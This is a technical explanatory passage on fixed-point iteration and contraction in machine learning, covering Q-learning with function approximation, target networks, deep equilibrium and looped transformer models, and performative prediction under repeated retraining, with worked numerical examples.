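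‖Q* − q*‖ ≤ ‖Q* − ΦKQ*‖/(1 − γ).

The numerator is the error from compressing and reconstructing the correct Q-function. Wang's two algorithms approach the fixed point with a sup-norm error that shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps. The framework also covers a neural network in which only the last layer is trained, provided that the frozen layers produce non-negative features whose sum is bounded, but not a network that learns its own features.

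The drawback is representation error, which can change the policy. In the earlier machine example, the correct values are 21.38 (good) and 17.24 (worn), with γ = 0.9. Suppose a program gives both states one shared value, computed as the plain average of their targets. The best shared value is 19.31, which is off by 2.07 in each state, and the bound allows an error ten times as large. Iteration converges reliably to 25, the solution of v = 2.5 + 0.9v. But because both states now have the same estimated value, the greedy owner never repairs, and a worn machine earns 10 in total instead of 17.24.

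### Penalising large weights

A second fix adds a penalty of η‖θ‖² to each least-squares fit, which pulls the weights towards zero. *Periodic Regularized Q-Learning* (Yang, Lim and Lee, 2026) shows that a large enough η always makes projected iteration a contraction. If the absolute values of the features for each state and action add up to at most 1, any η above 2 suffices. But the penalty changes the solution, and as η grows, the fitted values tend to zero regardless of the data.

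In the two-state example with p = 99%, the penalty changes the multiplier from 1.94 to about 2/(1.03 + η), so the iteration converges for η above 0.97. With zero rewards, it converges to the correct weight. If the rewards are instead −49 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the correct values are 50 and 100, which the features still represent exactly with θ = 50. Without a penalty, θ = 50 is the fixed point, but the iteration moves away from it. With η = 2, the iteration converges to θ ≈ −47, which gives values of −47 and −94. The regularised solution is −48.49/(η − 0.97), which is negative for every penalty large enough to make the iteration converge.

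Yang and colleagues combine the penalty with periodic target updates and prove that learning from samples converges, with bounds for finite running times. They also give counterexamples in which learning fails if either part is missing.

Baird's own remedy was to minimise the squared difference between V and TV by gradient descent, as in supervised learning. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent can't increase this loss. But a single sampled transition gives a biased estimate of the loss, because the squared error also includes the variance of the target. When a good machine runs, the two possible targets are 1.86 above and below the correct value of 21.38. A correct table therefore has an average squared error of about 3.5 there, and minimising the sampled loss favours tables with less variable targets. Removing this bias requires two independent samples of the next state, or a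 model of the environment. Mehta and Meyn also construct a problem in which the true squared Bellman error has two local minima, even though the features can represent Q* exactly.

### Target networks

A target network is a copy of the learned network. The algorithm computes its targets from this copy, which it holds fixed for m updates and then replaces with the current network. Between replacements, the targets do not depend on the weights being trained, so training is an ordinary regression problem.

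Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, analyzes target networks in the linear case, for averaged updates. When the program takes m steps between target updates, m = 1 gives linear Q-learning. As m grows, the program solves each regression more fully, and in the limit it performs projected iteration. A target network can therefore help if projected iteration converges and Q-learning does not. In Baird's example, a program that fully solves each regression performs exact value iteration.

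The Bellman maximum complicates the general analysis because the greedy policy can change from round to round. In each round, the error is multiplied by a matrix that depends on the policies. Lee uses the joint spectral radius, the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these matrices can produce. If it is below 1, there is a norm in which all the matrices contract. Lee proves that every sufficiently long target period leads to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation if this condition holds for projected iteration and the step size is small enough for the regressions to converge. The same is true of soft updates, which move the target network a fraction of the way towards the current network at each step, if that fraction is small enough.

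The two-state example doesn't meet this condition. With p = 99% and α = 0.1, a target period of m steps multiplies the weight by

1.94 − 0.94 · 0.897ᵐ,

which exceeds 1 for every m. A long period does slow the divergence. Over 100 updates, a target held fixed throughout lets the weight grow 1.94-fold, compared with more than 10,000-fold without a target network.

A target network can also cause divergence. Lee and Lim give an example with the same transitions, features 1 and −10, γ = 0.9 and 99% of the data from state 1. Projected iteration multiplies the weight by −4.03 in each round. Averaged Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct weight of 0 in one step, and so does sampled Q-learning, because an update in either state happens to set the weight to exactly 0. With a target network updated every two steps, the weight is multiplied by −0.80 between target updates and still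 converges, but with updates every three steps the factor is −1.44 and the weight diverges.

In the second example, the result is the opposite, and projected iteration converges while Q-learning diverges. There is one state with feature 10, again with γ = 0.9. Projected iteration multiplies the weight by 0.9 at each step, but Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −4. This is a weaker objection to Q-learning than the first example is to projected iteration, because Q-learning converges here with any positive step size below 0.2, while projected iteration has no step size to adjust.

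The choice of period matters even when everything converges. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for tabular Q-learning, where the Bellman operator is a contraction. Each replacement of the target then completes one inexact round of value iteration. A rough regression is good enough while the estimates are far off, but its error later limits their accuracy, as with any contraction applied with errors. Weissmann and colleagues therefore propose periods that grow by a factor of γ^(−2/3) at each replacement. At γ = 0.99, the period doubles about every 103 replacements. In their analysis, this schedule needs fewer samples than the best constant period by a logarithmic factor.

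They also trained a deep Q-network to land a simulated spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard test problem. Runs with short constant periods sometimes failed entirely, those with medium periods learned quickly but then stopped improving, and those with long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training stabilised the runs that started with short periods. Their theorem doesn't extend to neural networks, so this experiment is only an illustration.

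### Bounded weights without a unique limit

Changing how the program explores can prevent divergence without altering the learning rule. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that, under a suitable training policy, the weights of linear Q-learning eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability 1. The policy takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and otherwise chooses using a softmax of the estimated values. These values are rescaled so that, when the weight vector is large, the softmax's action probabilities depend only on the vector's direction.

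The reason is similar to the one behind Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's theorem. When the weights are very large, rewards hardly matter. If ε is small and the softmax is sharp, the program mostly takes the actions it rates highest, which are also the ones used in its targets. The data are then almost on-policy, and the average update shrinks the weights. Following the current estimates had the same effect in the one-state example above.

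*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate at which the weights approach a bounded region. The expected squared length of the weight vector is at most a constant plus a multiple of its initial value, and that multiple shrinks to zero. The proof covers the original algorithm on a single continuous run, without a target network, penalty or cap on the weights. It requires ε to be small enough, the softmax to be sharp enough, and every state to be reachable under random actions. Because the constant doesn't tend to zero, the theorem doesn't establish where the weights go within the region. For tabular Q-learning, by contrast, the paper proves convergence to Q*.

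Meyn's assumptions also guarantee that the projected Bellman equation has a solution. Mehta and Meyn show that this solution may not be unique, even when the features can represent Q* exactly. Their example has two states, two actions, γ = 0.75, and costs instead of rewards. One feature is Q* and the other is the Q-function for different costs. With ε = 0.001 and a sharp softmax, there are two stable solutions, one near the correct weights (1, 0) and one near (0, 1). The policy from the second solution has an expected discounted cost of 6.56 from the first state, compared with 2.92 for the optimal policy.

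Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times, for 5,000 steps each, from a starting point between the two solutions, chosen to divide the runs about evenly. Some runs approached the correct weights and others the wrong ones. They recommend repeating the training and keeping the policy that performs best in tests. In this example, purely random exploration would have worked better, because it leaves only the correct solution. But in other problems, a fixed training policy such as random exploration can leave the equation without any solution.

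With one weight, Q-learning provably converges to some solution under Meyn's policy. Existing theory doesn't rule out a permanent cycle with two weights, or more complex behaviour with more than two.

### Deep Q-networks

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the linear formula with a neural network, whose features change during training, so none of the linear theorems applies to it directly. It uses a target network and trains on past transitions stored in a replay buffer. These transitions come from earlier policies, so a DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad.

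Hado van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN variants on 57 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so any estimate above 100 in absolute value had to be wrong, though a smaller one could also be badly wrong. Many runs produced estimates above 100, but none diverged to infinity. Target networks made such estimates less common. This agrees with the linear analysis, in which a target network can slow or prevent growth.

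In *Does DQN Learn?*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) generated 100 random MDPs with ten states and ten actions, trained DQN on them from random initial networks, and measured how far the greedy policy was from optimal before and after training. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than they started with, and about 20% with a much worse one. Each MDP has only 100 state-action pairs, so a table of action values would have fitted easily and would have converged with enough data. Gopalan and Thoppe acknowledge that better settings might have improved the DQN results, so they also looked for failures in a simpler algorithm.

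That algorithm keeps the replay buffer, the target network and ε-greedy exploration, which takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated one otherwise, but it uses a linear formula. The test problem had two states, two actions and two features that can represent Q* exactly. Three runs started from the same weights, for which the greedy policy was already optimal. One converged to the optimal policy, another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up alternating between two suboptimal policies.

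Gopalan and Thoppe attribute the alternation to the sudden change in ε-greedy behaviour when two actions swap places in the ranking. The swap happens at a boundary between two regions of weights, each with its own greedy policy and therefore its own data distribution. If the average update on each side points towards the boundary, the weights stay close to it while the policy keeps switching. A plot of the weights would show them settling down, even though both policies may be poor.

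## Neural networks that iterate to a fixed point

The iterations in the previous sections changed a model's weights or its estimates of future reward. Some networks also iterate every time they run, with their weights fixed. They repeatedly update a hidden state z, the list of numbers that holds the network's intermediate results, while the input x, such as an image or a sentence, stays the same. Each input therefore defines its own map, z ↦ f(z, x), and a contraction argument has to hold for every input separately.

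### Deep equilibrium models

An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A deep equilibrium model, which Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2019, has a single block of layers f and defines its hidden state as the solution of

z = f(z, x).

The model can find the solution z* by applying the block until the state stops changing, or by using any other equation solver. A final layer then turns z* into an answer.

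This saves memory in training. To compute gradients, an ordinary network has to store the intermediate results of every layer. For an equilibrium model, differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to a weight θ gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to z at the solution. The formula doesn't involve the path by which the solver reached z*, so the solver's intermediate states needn't be kept.

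But the equation may have no solution or several, and I − J may have no inverse. Both problems disappear if, for every x, f is a contraction in z with a factor q below 1. Banach's theorem then gives exactly one solution for each input. The inverse exists because J shortens every nonzero vector, so only the zero vector satisfies v = Jv.

The single-unit network f(z, x) = max(0, wz + x) shows what can happen otherwise. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a common final step in a network layer.

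| w | x | Solutions | Iteration from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | converges to 6 |
| −2 | 3 | 1 | alternates between 0 and 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 and 1 | stays at 0 |
| 2 | 1 | none | grows without limit |

The map is a contraction only if w lies strictly between −1 and 1. When w = −2, it is not a contraction, but the equation still has exactly one solution for every x. Plain iteration does not converge to that solution when x is positive.

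### Monotone operators

In *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, Winston and Kolter (2020) build networks on a weaker condition that covers this case. For a single unit, the condition is w ≤ 1 − m for some m > 0. For a layer z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b), it requires every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W, (W + Wᵀ)/2, to be at most 1 − m, so large negative eigenvalues are allowed. The equation then has exactly one solution for every input.

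Training would normally push W out of this set, so Winston and Kolter write it as

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B instead. The term −AᵀA can only lower the eigenvalues of the symmetric part, and B − Bᵀ cancels out of it. Every choice of A and B therefore satisfies the condition.

To find the solution, one can damp the iteration, moving only part of the way at each step:

z ← ReLU(z − α[(I − W)z − Ux − b]).

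For any positive α, this map has the same fixed points as the original one. To see when it contracts, let d be the difference between two states, and let M be the largest factor by which I − W stretches a vector. Before the ReLU, the step turns d into d − α(I − W)d, whose squared length is

‖d‖² − 2α d·(I − W)d + α²‖(I − W)d‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²M²)‖d‖².

The ReLU never increases distances, so the damped step is a contraction whenever α is below 2m/M². Banach's theorem therefore applies to the damped map, which has the same solution as the original. In the example with w = −2 and x = 3, both m and M are 3. With α = 0.25, the contraction factor is 0.25, and the iterates 0, 0.75, 0.94, 0.98, … converge to 1.

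The choice of solver still matters. In one of Winston and Kolter's trained image classifiers, the damped iteration failed to converge for α above 0.125. They also trained networks that satisfied the monotone condition but found the fixed point with Broyden's method, a general-purpose equation solver, using up to 300 iterations. Training diverged within a few passes over the data, just as it did for networks without the condition.

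Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, reach a similar condition by letting the state evolve in continuous time, at a rate equal to f(z, x) − z. This system has the same equilibria as the step-by-step version but contracts for more weight matrices. If W is symmetric, a largest eigenvalue below 1 is sufficient. Their test also certifies a larger set of matrices for activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, than for those whose slope may be anywhere between −1 and 1. The system contracts in a weighted Euclidean distance whose weights depend on W.

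### What the constraint costs

A common way to guarantee contraction in large image models, which combine many kinds of layer, is to bound each layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase a distance. The bounds multiply when one layer follows another and add when the network sums two outputs. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) uses these rules to bound the Lipschitz constant of an existing equilibrium model for images, and replaces the parts that make the bound too large.

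Two standard parts of modern networks, residual connections and normalisation, can magnify differences between inputs. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, z + g(z), so its Lipschitz bound is 1 plus that of g, and exceeds 1 unless g is constant. Sato and Iiduka instead use the weighted average (1 − a)z + a·g(z), which contracts if g does. Normalisation divides a group of values by their standard deviation. When the values are almost equal, this can magnify differences by a factor of about 316, even with the usual safeguard against division by zero. Their model subtracts the mean but does not divide. It also caps the size of the convolution weights and reduces the slope of the ReLU.

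They trained models with 10 million parameters on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs that also served in the edge-of-stability experiments.

| Model | Bound on the factor | Test accuracy | Iterations per test image | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 93.23% | 18.0 | 1× |
| Lipschitz | 14.43 | 93.73% | 15.5 | 1.28× |
| Lipschitz | 1.0 | 91.44% | 4.8 | 3.33× |
| Lipschitz | 0.03 | 90.47% | 2.0 | 4.75× |

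The standard model used all 18 iterations it was allowed. Only the model in the last row is guaranteed to converge, since Banach's theorem requires a factor strictly below 1, and that model loses 2.8 points of accuracy. With a factor of 0.03, two iterations reduce the error to less than a thousandth of its initial value, so a nominally infinitely deep network does little more than apply its block twice.

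The bound is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every layer expands distances as much as it can, all in the same direction. When Sato and Iiduka removed the cap on the convolution weights from the model with a bound of 1.0, accuracy rose to 91.94% and the average number of test iterations fell to 3.7. Restoring ordinary residual connections raised accuracy to 93.35%, slightly above the standard model, but tripled the number of iterations to 14.5.

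Accuracy falls partly because contraction limits how strongly the solution can react to the input. If a change of input alters f(z, x) by at most ε for every z, then by the perturbation bound the solution moves by at most ε/(1 − q). With q = 0.03, iterating to the fixed point therefore adds almost nothing to the sensitivity of a single pass.

This limit is less strict if the contraction factor may vary with the input. The map z ↦ (1 − 1/x)z + x contracts for every x ≥ 1, and its fixed point is x². As x grows, the fixed point becomes more sensitive to x, but the iteration slows down, with a contraction factor of 0.99 at x = 100. Gokhale and colleagues let the factor vary by making the weights depend on the input, and report "competitive accuracy" on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their method restricts the weights more than Winston and Kolter's fastest solver would require,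 but it avoids inverting a large matrix, which becomes impractical for networks that operate on large graphs.

### Looped transformers and the input

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its own output. It needs fewer parameters than an ordinary transformer of the same depth, and it may solve harder problems by running more loops. Unlike a model that reasons by writing text, it keeps its intermediate results in the hidden state.

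Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, distinguishes two ways to supply the input. The block can receive it at every loop, as an equilibrium model does; the looped-transformer literature calls this recall. Or the input can set only the starting state, after which the loop computes z ← f(z). A contraction is useless in this second design because, by Banach's theorem, every starting state leads to the same fixed point, so every input gets the same answer.

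A loop without recall can do slightly better if it has several attracting fixed points. For example, z ← tanh(2z) takes every positive starting value to about 0.96 and every negative one to about −0.96, so the result depends on the sign of the input but not its size. Labovich proves that for almost all choices of weights in a smooth network without recall, the fixed points are isolated from one another, so the input can only determine which of these preset points the network reaches. Such a network is also hard to train. Near the fixed point at 0.96, each further iteration multiplies the effect of a small change in the starting value by about 0.17, so the training signal from the input vanishes exponentially.

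With recall, the network receives the input x at every iteration, so each input defines its own map. The loop z ← 0.5z + x, for example, contracts with factor 0.5 for every x and converges to 2x from any starting value of z.

In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) tested the difference on language models with 60 million parameters. In their attractor model, a conventional transformer proposes a prediction and a smaller looped module refines it. When they added the proposal to the state at every loop, 99.7% of tokens converged within the iteration limit. When they used the proposal only to set the starting state, just 12.4% converged, and perplexity rose from 34 to 52. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 34 corresponds to an even guess among 34 tokens. The loop without recall probably failed to converge on most tokens because training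 for good predictions works against learning an input-blind contraction, which would always converge but would erase the proposal.

### Three conditions for a useful loop

Labovich argues that a looped model can safely run for any number of loops only if it meets three conditions.

- *Local attraction.* The fixed point is locally stable: the derivative of the loop map there has spectral radius below 1.
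- *Input-dependence.* The fixed point changes with the input, and not merely by jumping between a few preset values.
- *Geometry.* The weights that satisfy the first two conditions form a broad region, so that training can find it and stay in it.

The third condition explains why it matters where the input enters. The usual design, external recall, mixes the input into the state before the block processes it. Labovich also tries internal recall, in which the state passes through unchanged and the input affects only the update that the block adds to it. In a version with one layer and one dimension, g is the slope of the mixing function with respect to the state, and h is the slope of the block's update. External recall multiplies a small disturbance by (1 + h)g at each loop, and internal recall multiplies it by 1 + hg. With g = 0.5, external recall is stable for h between −3 and 1, and internal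 recall for h between −4 and 0. The ranges are equally wide, but a block whose slopes are all near zero, some slightly positive and some slightly negative, is stable only with external recall.

Outer normalisation, which rescales the state after each layer's update, makes stability easier to achieve in both designs because it multiplies the loop's derivative by factors that can be well below 1. In tests on sudoku, the derivative had a spectral radius below 1 at every state that converged, and leaving the normalisation factors out of the calculation raised the radius substantially.

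Labovich trained small single-layer models on chess, sudoku and prefix sums, which are running totals over a string of bits. The tests included harder problems than the training data, and the comparison favoured models that were still accurate on them after 500 loops. For prefix sums, the training strings had 32 bits and the hard test strings had 512. No model without recall solved any of the long strings. Labovich attributes this to the fixed points changing with the length of the string, so that a choice among them learned at 32 bits doesn't carry over. The best model with outer normalisation beat the best one without it by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess, and both reached the maximum score on prefix sums.

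Some models that met all three conditions still performed poorly, so Labovich describes the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The guarantee is also only local, so it doesn't ensure that the loop starts close enough to the fixed point to reach it.

### Parcae

Large looped language models have often failed in training because the hidden state grew without limit. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, trace this to one part of the loop. They write the update as

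zₖ₊₁ = Azₖ + Be + R(zₖ, e),

where e is the encoded input, A and B are matrices, and R contains the attention and the other nonlinear operations. Without R, this is a linear iteration, which converges from every starting state exactly when the spectral radius of A is below 1. Earlier designs did not ensure this. If the loop simply adds the input to the state, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. If the loop joins the two and applies a trained matrix, the spectral radius can take any value.

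The training runs matched this analysis: the spectral radius of the learned matrix A reached 1 or more in the runs that diverged and stayed below 1 in those that converged. Parcae, the new architecture, makes A a diagonal matrix whose entries have the form e⁻ˢ with s positive, so every entry stays between 0 and 1 throughout training. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. The earlier design converged only at the lowest rate, a version that normalises the state converged at the two lowest, and Parcae converged at all five. Parcae also reached up to 6.3% lower perplexity than earlier looped models of the same size trained on the same data.

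However, the constraint applies only to the linear part, so it doesn't make the whole map a contraction. For example, in a one-dimensional loop with A = 0.5 and R(z) = 3 tanh(z), the state settles near 6 or −6, depending on the sign of the starting value. If R(z) = −3 tanh(z) instead, the state ends up alternating between about 1.92 and −1.92. In both cases, the linear part would converge to 0 by itself.

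The state does stay bounded in both cases. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of Parcae. Because the block normalises what it reads, its update can never exceed some size c. If the largest entry of A is a, then in the long run the state can't exceed c/(1 − a), which is 6 in the example. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point, but not that the loop converges to one.

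Buehlmaier tested convergence with random weights. For each of five values of a, from 0.3 to 0.95, one or two out of ten networks failed to settle within 20,000 loops. Among wider networks, with a = 0.9 and 256 numbers per token, 29% failed to settle.

The networks that settled were locally stable, but the loop contracts only in a specially chosen norm, not in the usual distance. With a = 0.3, the spectral radius at the fixed point averaged 0.84, but a single loop could multiply some disturbances by 1.88. A disturbance can therefore nearly double before it dies out, much as with the matrix in the first section. Retaining more of the previous state slows convergence. At a spectral radius of 0.84, a small disturbance eventually shrinks a hundredfold about every 27 loops. With a = 0.95, the average spectral radius was 0.988, and the same reduction takes about 380 loops.

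### Solving for the fixed point

An attractor model iterates until the relative change in its state falls below a threshold, rather than for a set number of loops. Its solver combines several past states to speed up convergence. Training takes no more memory as the number of iterations grows, whereas Parcae has to store the results of several loops. With 770 million parameters, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's model reached a perplexity of 12.1, against 12.5 for Parcae and 13.1 for an ordinary transformer. Across the three sizes they tested, it used 25 to 31% less computation in training than Parcae.

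Their theory applies Banach's theorem to a closed ball, assuming that the loop maps the ball into itself and contracts there. They state that an arbitrary trained block may not meet this assumption, although in their experiments the derivative at the solution usually had a norm below 1.

They also argue that training itself keeps the loop stable. The exact gradient contains the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, and this should stop gradient descent from crossing into the unstable region. But an eigenvalue can also leave the stable range through −1, where the corresponding factor is only 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Gradient descent also moves in finite steps, which can jump over the region where the factor is large if that region is narrow. And most of their language models were trained with an approximation that replaces the inverse with the identity matrix,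 so their gradients did not contain this factor. The theory therefore only partly explains the stability they observed in experiments.

In the trained models, the first proposal was already close to the fixed point, and using it directly, without the solver, barely reduced the quality of the predictions. Parcae, by contrast, kept improving until about 8 loops, the average number in its training. In the language models trained with the solver, solving for a fixed point therefore seems to help mainly by giving the conventional part of the network a better training target. Looping was meant to provide a different benefit, the ability to solve harder problems by running longer.

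### A settled state can be wrong

When value iteration converges, its limit is correct because the Bellman equation describes the problem itself. In a trained network, a solution of z = f(z, x) is only a state that another pass through the block would leave unchanged. If the loop contracts, any starting state leads to the same answer, and a small enough change to the map moves that answer only slightly. These properties are all forms of stability, and they don't establish that the answer is correct.

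Any answer can be the stable fixed point of a contraction. For any function g from inputs x to answers, the map z ↦ (z + g(x))/2 contracts with factor 0.5, and iterating it converges to g(x). If g(x) is a wrong solution to a sudoku, the iteration converges to it at the same rate as it would to the right one.

In the experiments, converging to a fixed point did not guarantee good results. The small attractor model converged on nearly all tokens but had a perplexity of 34. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult puzzles, a version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% and one with 7 million solved 54.3%, although both produce their answers by solving for a fixed point.

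A model can even lose the right answer as its state settles. Buehlmaier trained a model with 32 numbers per token to copy a symbol to a later position in a sequence. Attention could reach back only one position, so the symbol had to travel one step per loop. Training always used 8 loops. With six positions in between, the model copied the symbol correctly every time after 8 loops, 89% of the time after 9, and 42% after 10. From 12 loops on, its accuracy was no better than chance, including after the state had settled.

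Training had made the fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius there from 0.84 to about 0.72 for the two inputs that Buehlmaier examined. But at the eighth loop, where the model gave correct answers, the spectral radius was above 1. The model had learned to produce the answer while the state was still changing, because training never rewarded correct answers at later loops. The settled state may still contain the symbol in some form, but the model's output layer could not recover it.

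Training the model with a random number of loops between 7 and 16 made it usable across that range. In the better of two runs, accuracy was 94% after 8 loops, but it fell when the model ran for more loops than it had in training.

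## Models retrained on data they influence

In all the iterations so far, the environment or data source stayed the same. But a deployed model can change the data its developers use to train the next one, so retraining is an iteration in which each step includes the outside world's response to the current model.

When a bank predicts a high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also change their finances to get a better score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the general theory of such feedback. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is called performative because it performs an act instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026). A performative prediction can also make itself false, as when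 a navigation system sends so many drivers down the route it predicts will be fastest that the route becomes congested.

Suppose a bank predicts a single default rate θ for a group of borrowers, and their true default rate is 0.06 + 0.4θ because the bank charges higher interest when it expects more defaults. If the first model predicts no defaults, 6% of the borrowers default. A model retrained on these data predicts 6%, the bank raises its interest rate, and 8.4% default. The next rounds give 9.4% and 9.7%, and the sequence approaches 10%. When the model predicts 10%, 10% of the borrowers default, so retraining returns the same model.

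In general, let D(θ) be the distribution of the data z after the deployment of a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss. Retraining applies the map

G(θ) = the w that minimises the average of ℓ(z; w) over data from D(θ).

A fixed point of G is a performatively stable point, a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces. The performative risk PR(θ) is the loss the developer incurs by deploying θ, which is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ). A performatively optimal model minimises this risk.

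The stable model can differ from the one with the lowest performative risk. With squared error as its loss, the bank has a performative risk of 0.06 + 0.28θ + 0.2θ². This is 0.09 at the stable point, but only 0.06 if the bank predicts no defaults, because interest rates then stay low and there are fewer defaults to miss. Retraining doesn't find this model, because each round fits the current data without accounting for how the new model will change it.

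### Why weak feedback gives a contraction

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three numbers.

- *Sensitivity ε.* Moving the parameters by a distance of 1 moves D(θ) by at most ε in the Wasserstein distance.
- *Strong convexity μ.* For every data point, the loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction of parameter space.
- *Joint smoothness β.* The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the data.

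The theorem is that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/μ) · ‖θ − θ′‖.

To prove it, let w = G(θ) and w′ = G(θ′) be the models that result from retraining after the deployment of θ and θ′. Let g(v) and g′(v) be the average gradients at v on the two sets of data. If the parameters are unconstrained, g(w) and g′(w′) are both zero. Strong convexity makes the gradient g change by at least μ‖w − w′‖ between w and w′, so

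μ‖w − w′‖ ≤ ‖g(w′)‖ = ‖g(w′) − g′(w′)‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖.

The last step compares the same model w′ on two sets of data that are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. The gradient changes by at most β per unit of this distance, and dividing by μ completes the proof with a factor of εβ/μ. When the parameters must stay in a closed convex region, the optimality conditions at its boundary give the same factor.

If ε is below μ/β, Banach's theorem gives a unique performatively stable point, and repeated retraining converges to it from any initial model. In the bank example, μ and β are both 2, so the contraction factor εβ/μ equals the sensitivity ε, which is 0.4.

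The condition is strict. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, it held only at a sensitivity of 0.01. Taking one gradient step per deployment, instead of retraining fully, also gives a contraction, but the proof requires weaker feedback. When μ = β = 1, it requires ε below 0.5 even for very small steps, while full retraining requires ε below 1. With finite data, the original guarantee also requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of features.

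### Past the threshold

Suppose that the loss is the squared error and that deploying θ makes every data point equal to 1 + εθ. Then β = μ, so the threshold is ε = 1, and each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. At ε = 1 there is no stable point, and retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. At ε = 1.2 the stable point is −5, but retraining moves θ away from it. Starting from 0, θ is about 26 after ten rounds and continues to grow.

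Strong convexity is also needed to guarantee that retraining converges. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the best response is −1. The outcome then becomes negative, and the best response is 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever for any ε > 0, however small.

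The argument also fails when a small change in the prediction makes outcomes jump, because no finite ε describes such a response. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help, and the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In a simple version, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. No single prediction is stable, and retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1.

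### Converging to the worst model

Even below the threshold, retraining can converge to the worst possible model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with the loss −βθz + μθ²/2 and all the data at z = εθ. With μ = β = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10, retraining converges to θ = 0, where the model's loss on the data it produces is highest.

With the data at 0.75θ, the best new model is 0.75θ. Retraining is therefore a contraction with factor 0.75, and it converges to 0 from every start. But the performative risk is

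PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at 0. The unique stable point is the worst model available, and the best ones are at −10 and 10. Here is what happens if the developer happens to start at 10, with a loss of −25.

| Retraining | θ | Loss on the data used for retraining | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | −28.1 | −14.1 |
| 2 | 5.63 | −15.8 | −7.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | −8.9 | −4.4 |
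| limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retraining looks like an improvement because it lowers the loss on the current data. The first lowers it from −25 to −28.1, but deploying the new model changes the data, and the loss rises to −14.1. When the developer retrains again, the loss falls a little on the new data, then rises by more after deployment. The process settles at a loss of 0, where no test on the current data shows that a better model exists.

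Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal points are never more than 2εB/μ apart, where B is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is informative when both ε and B are small. In Miller and colleagues' example, B is 10 and the bound is 15, but no model is more than 10 from the stable point. In the bank example, the bound is 0.8 in an interval of length 1, but the stable and optimal points are only 0.1 apart.

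Miller and colleagues assume that deploying any weighted average of two models produces data on which every model's loss is at most its loss on the same weighted mixture of the two models' data. The performative risk then has a curvature of at least μ − 2εβ, so it is convex if ε is at most μ/(2β), which is half the threshold for convergence. Between the two thresholds, retraining is sure to converge, but its limit may maximise the risk.

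A convex risk makes the optimum easier to find, but retraining may still miss it. The bank's risk is convex, but retraining settles at 10% instead of 0. To find the optimum, the developer needs some knowledge of how the data respond to the model. The developer can deploy slightly different models and compare their losses, or first estimate the response and then optimise against the estimate. Miller and colleagues show that the second method needs far fewer samples when the model's effect on the data is a linear shift.

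### Stability without the contraction condition

When εβ/μ exceeds 1, simple retraining may fail, but another algorithm might still find a stable point. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that just past this threshold, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists don't expect an efficient general algorithm for either problem.

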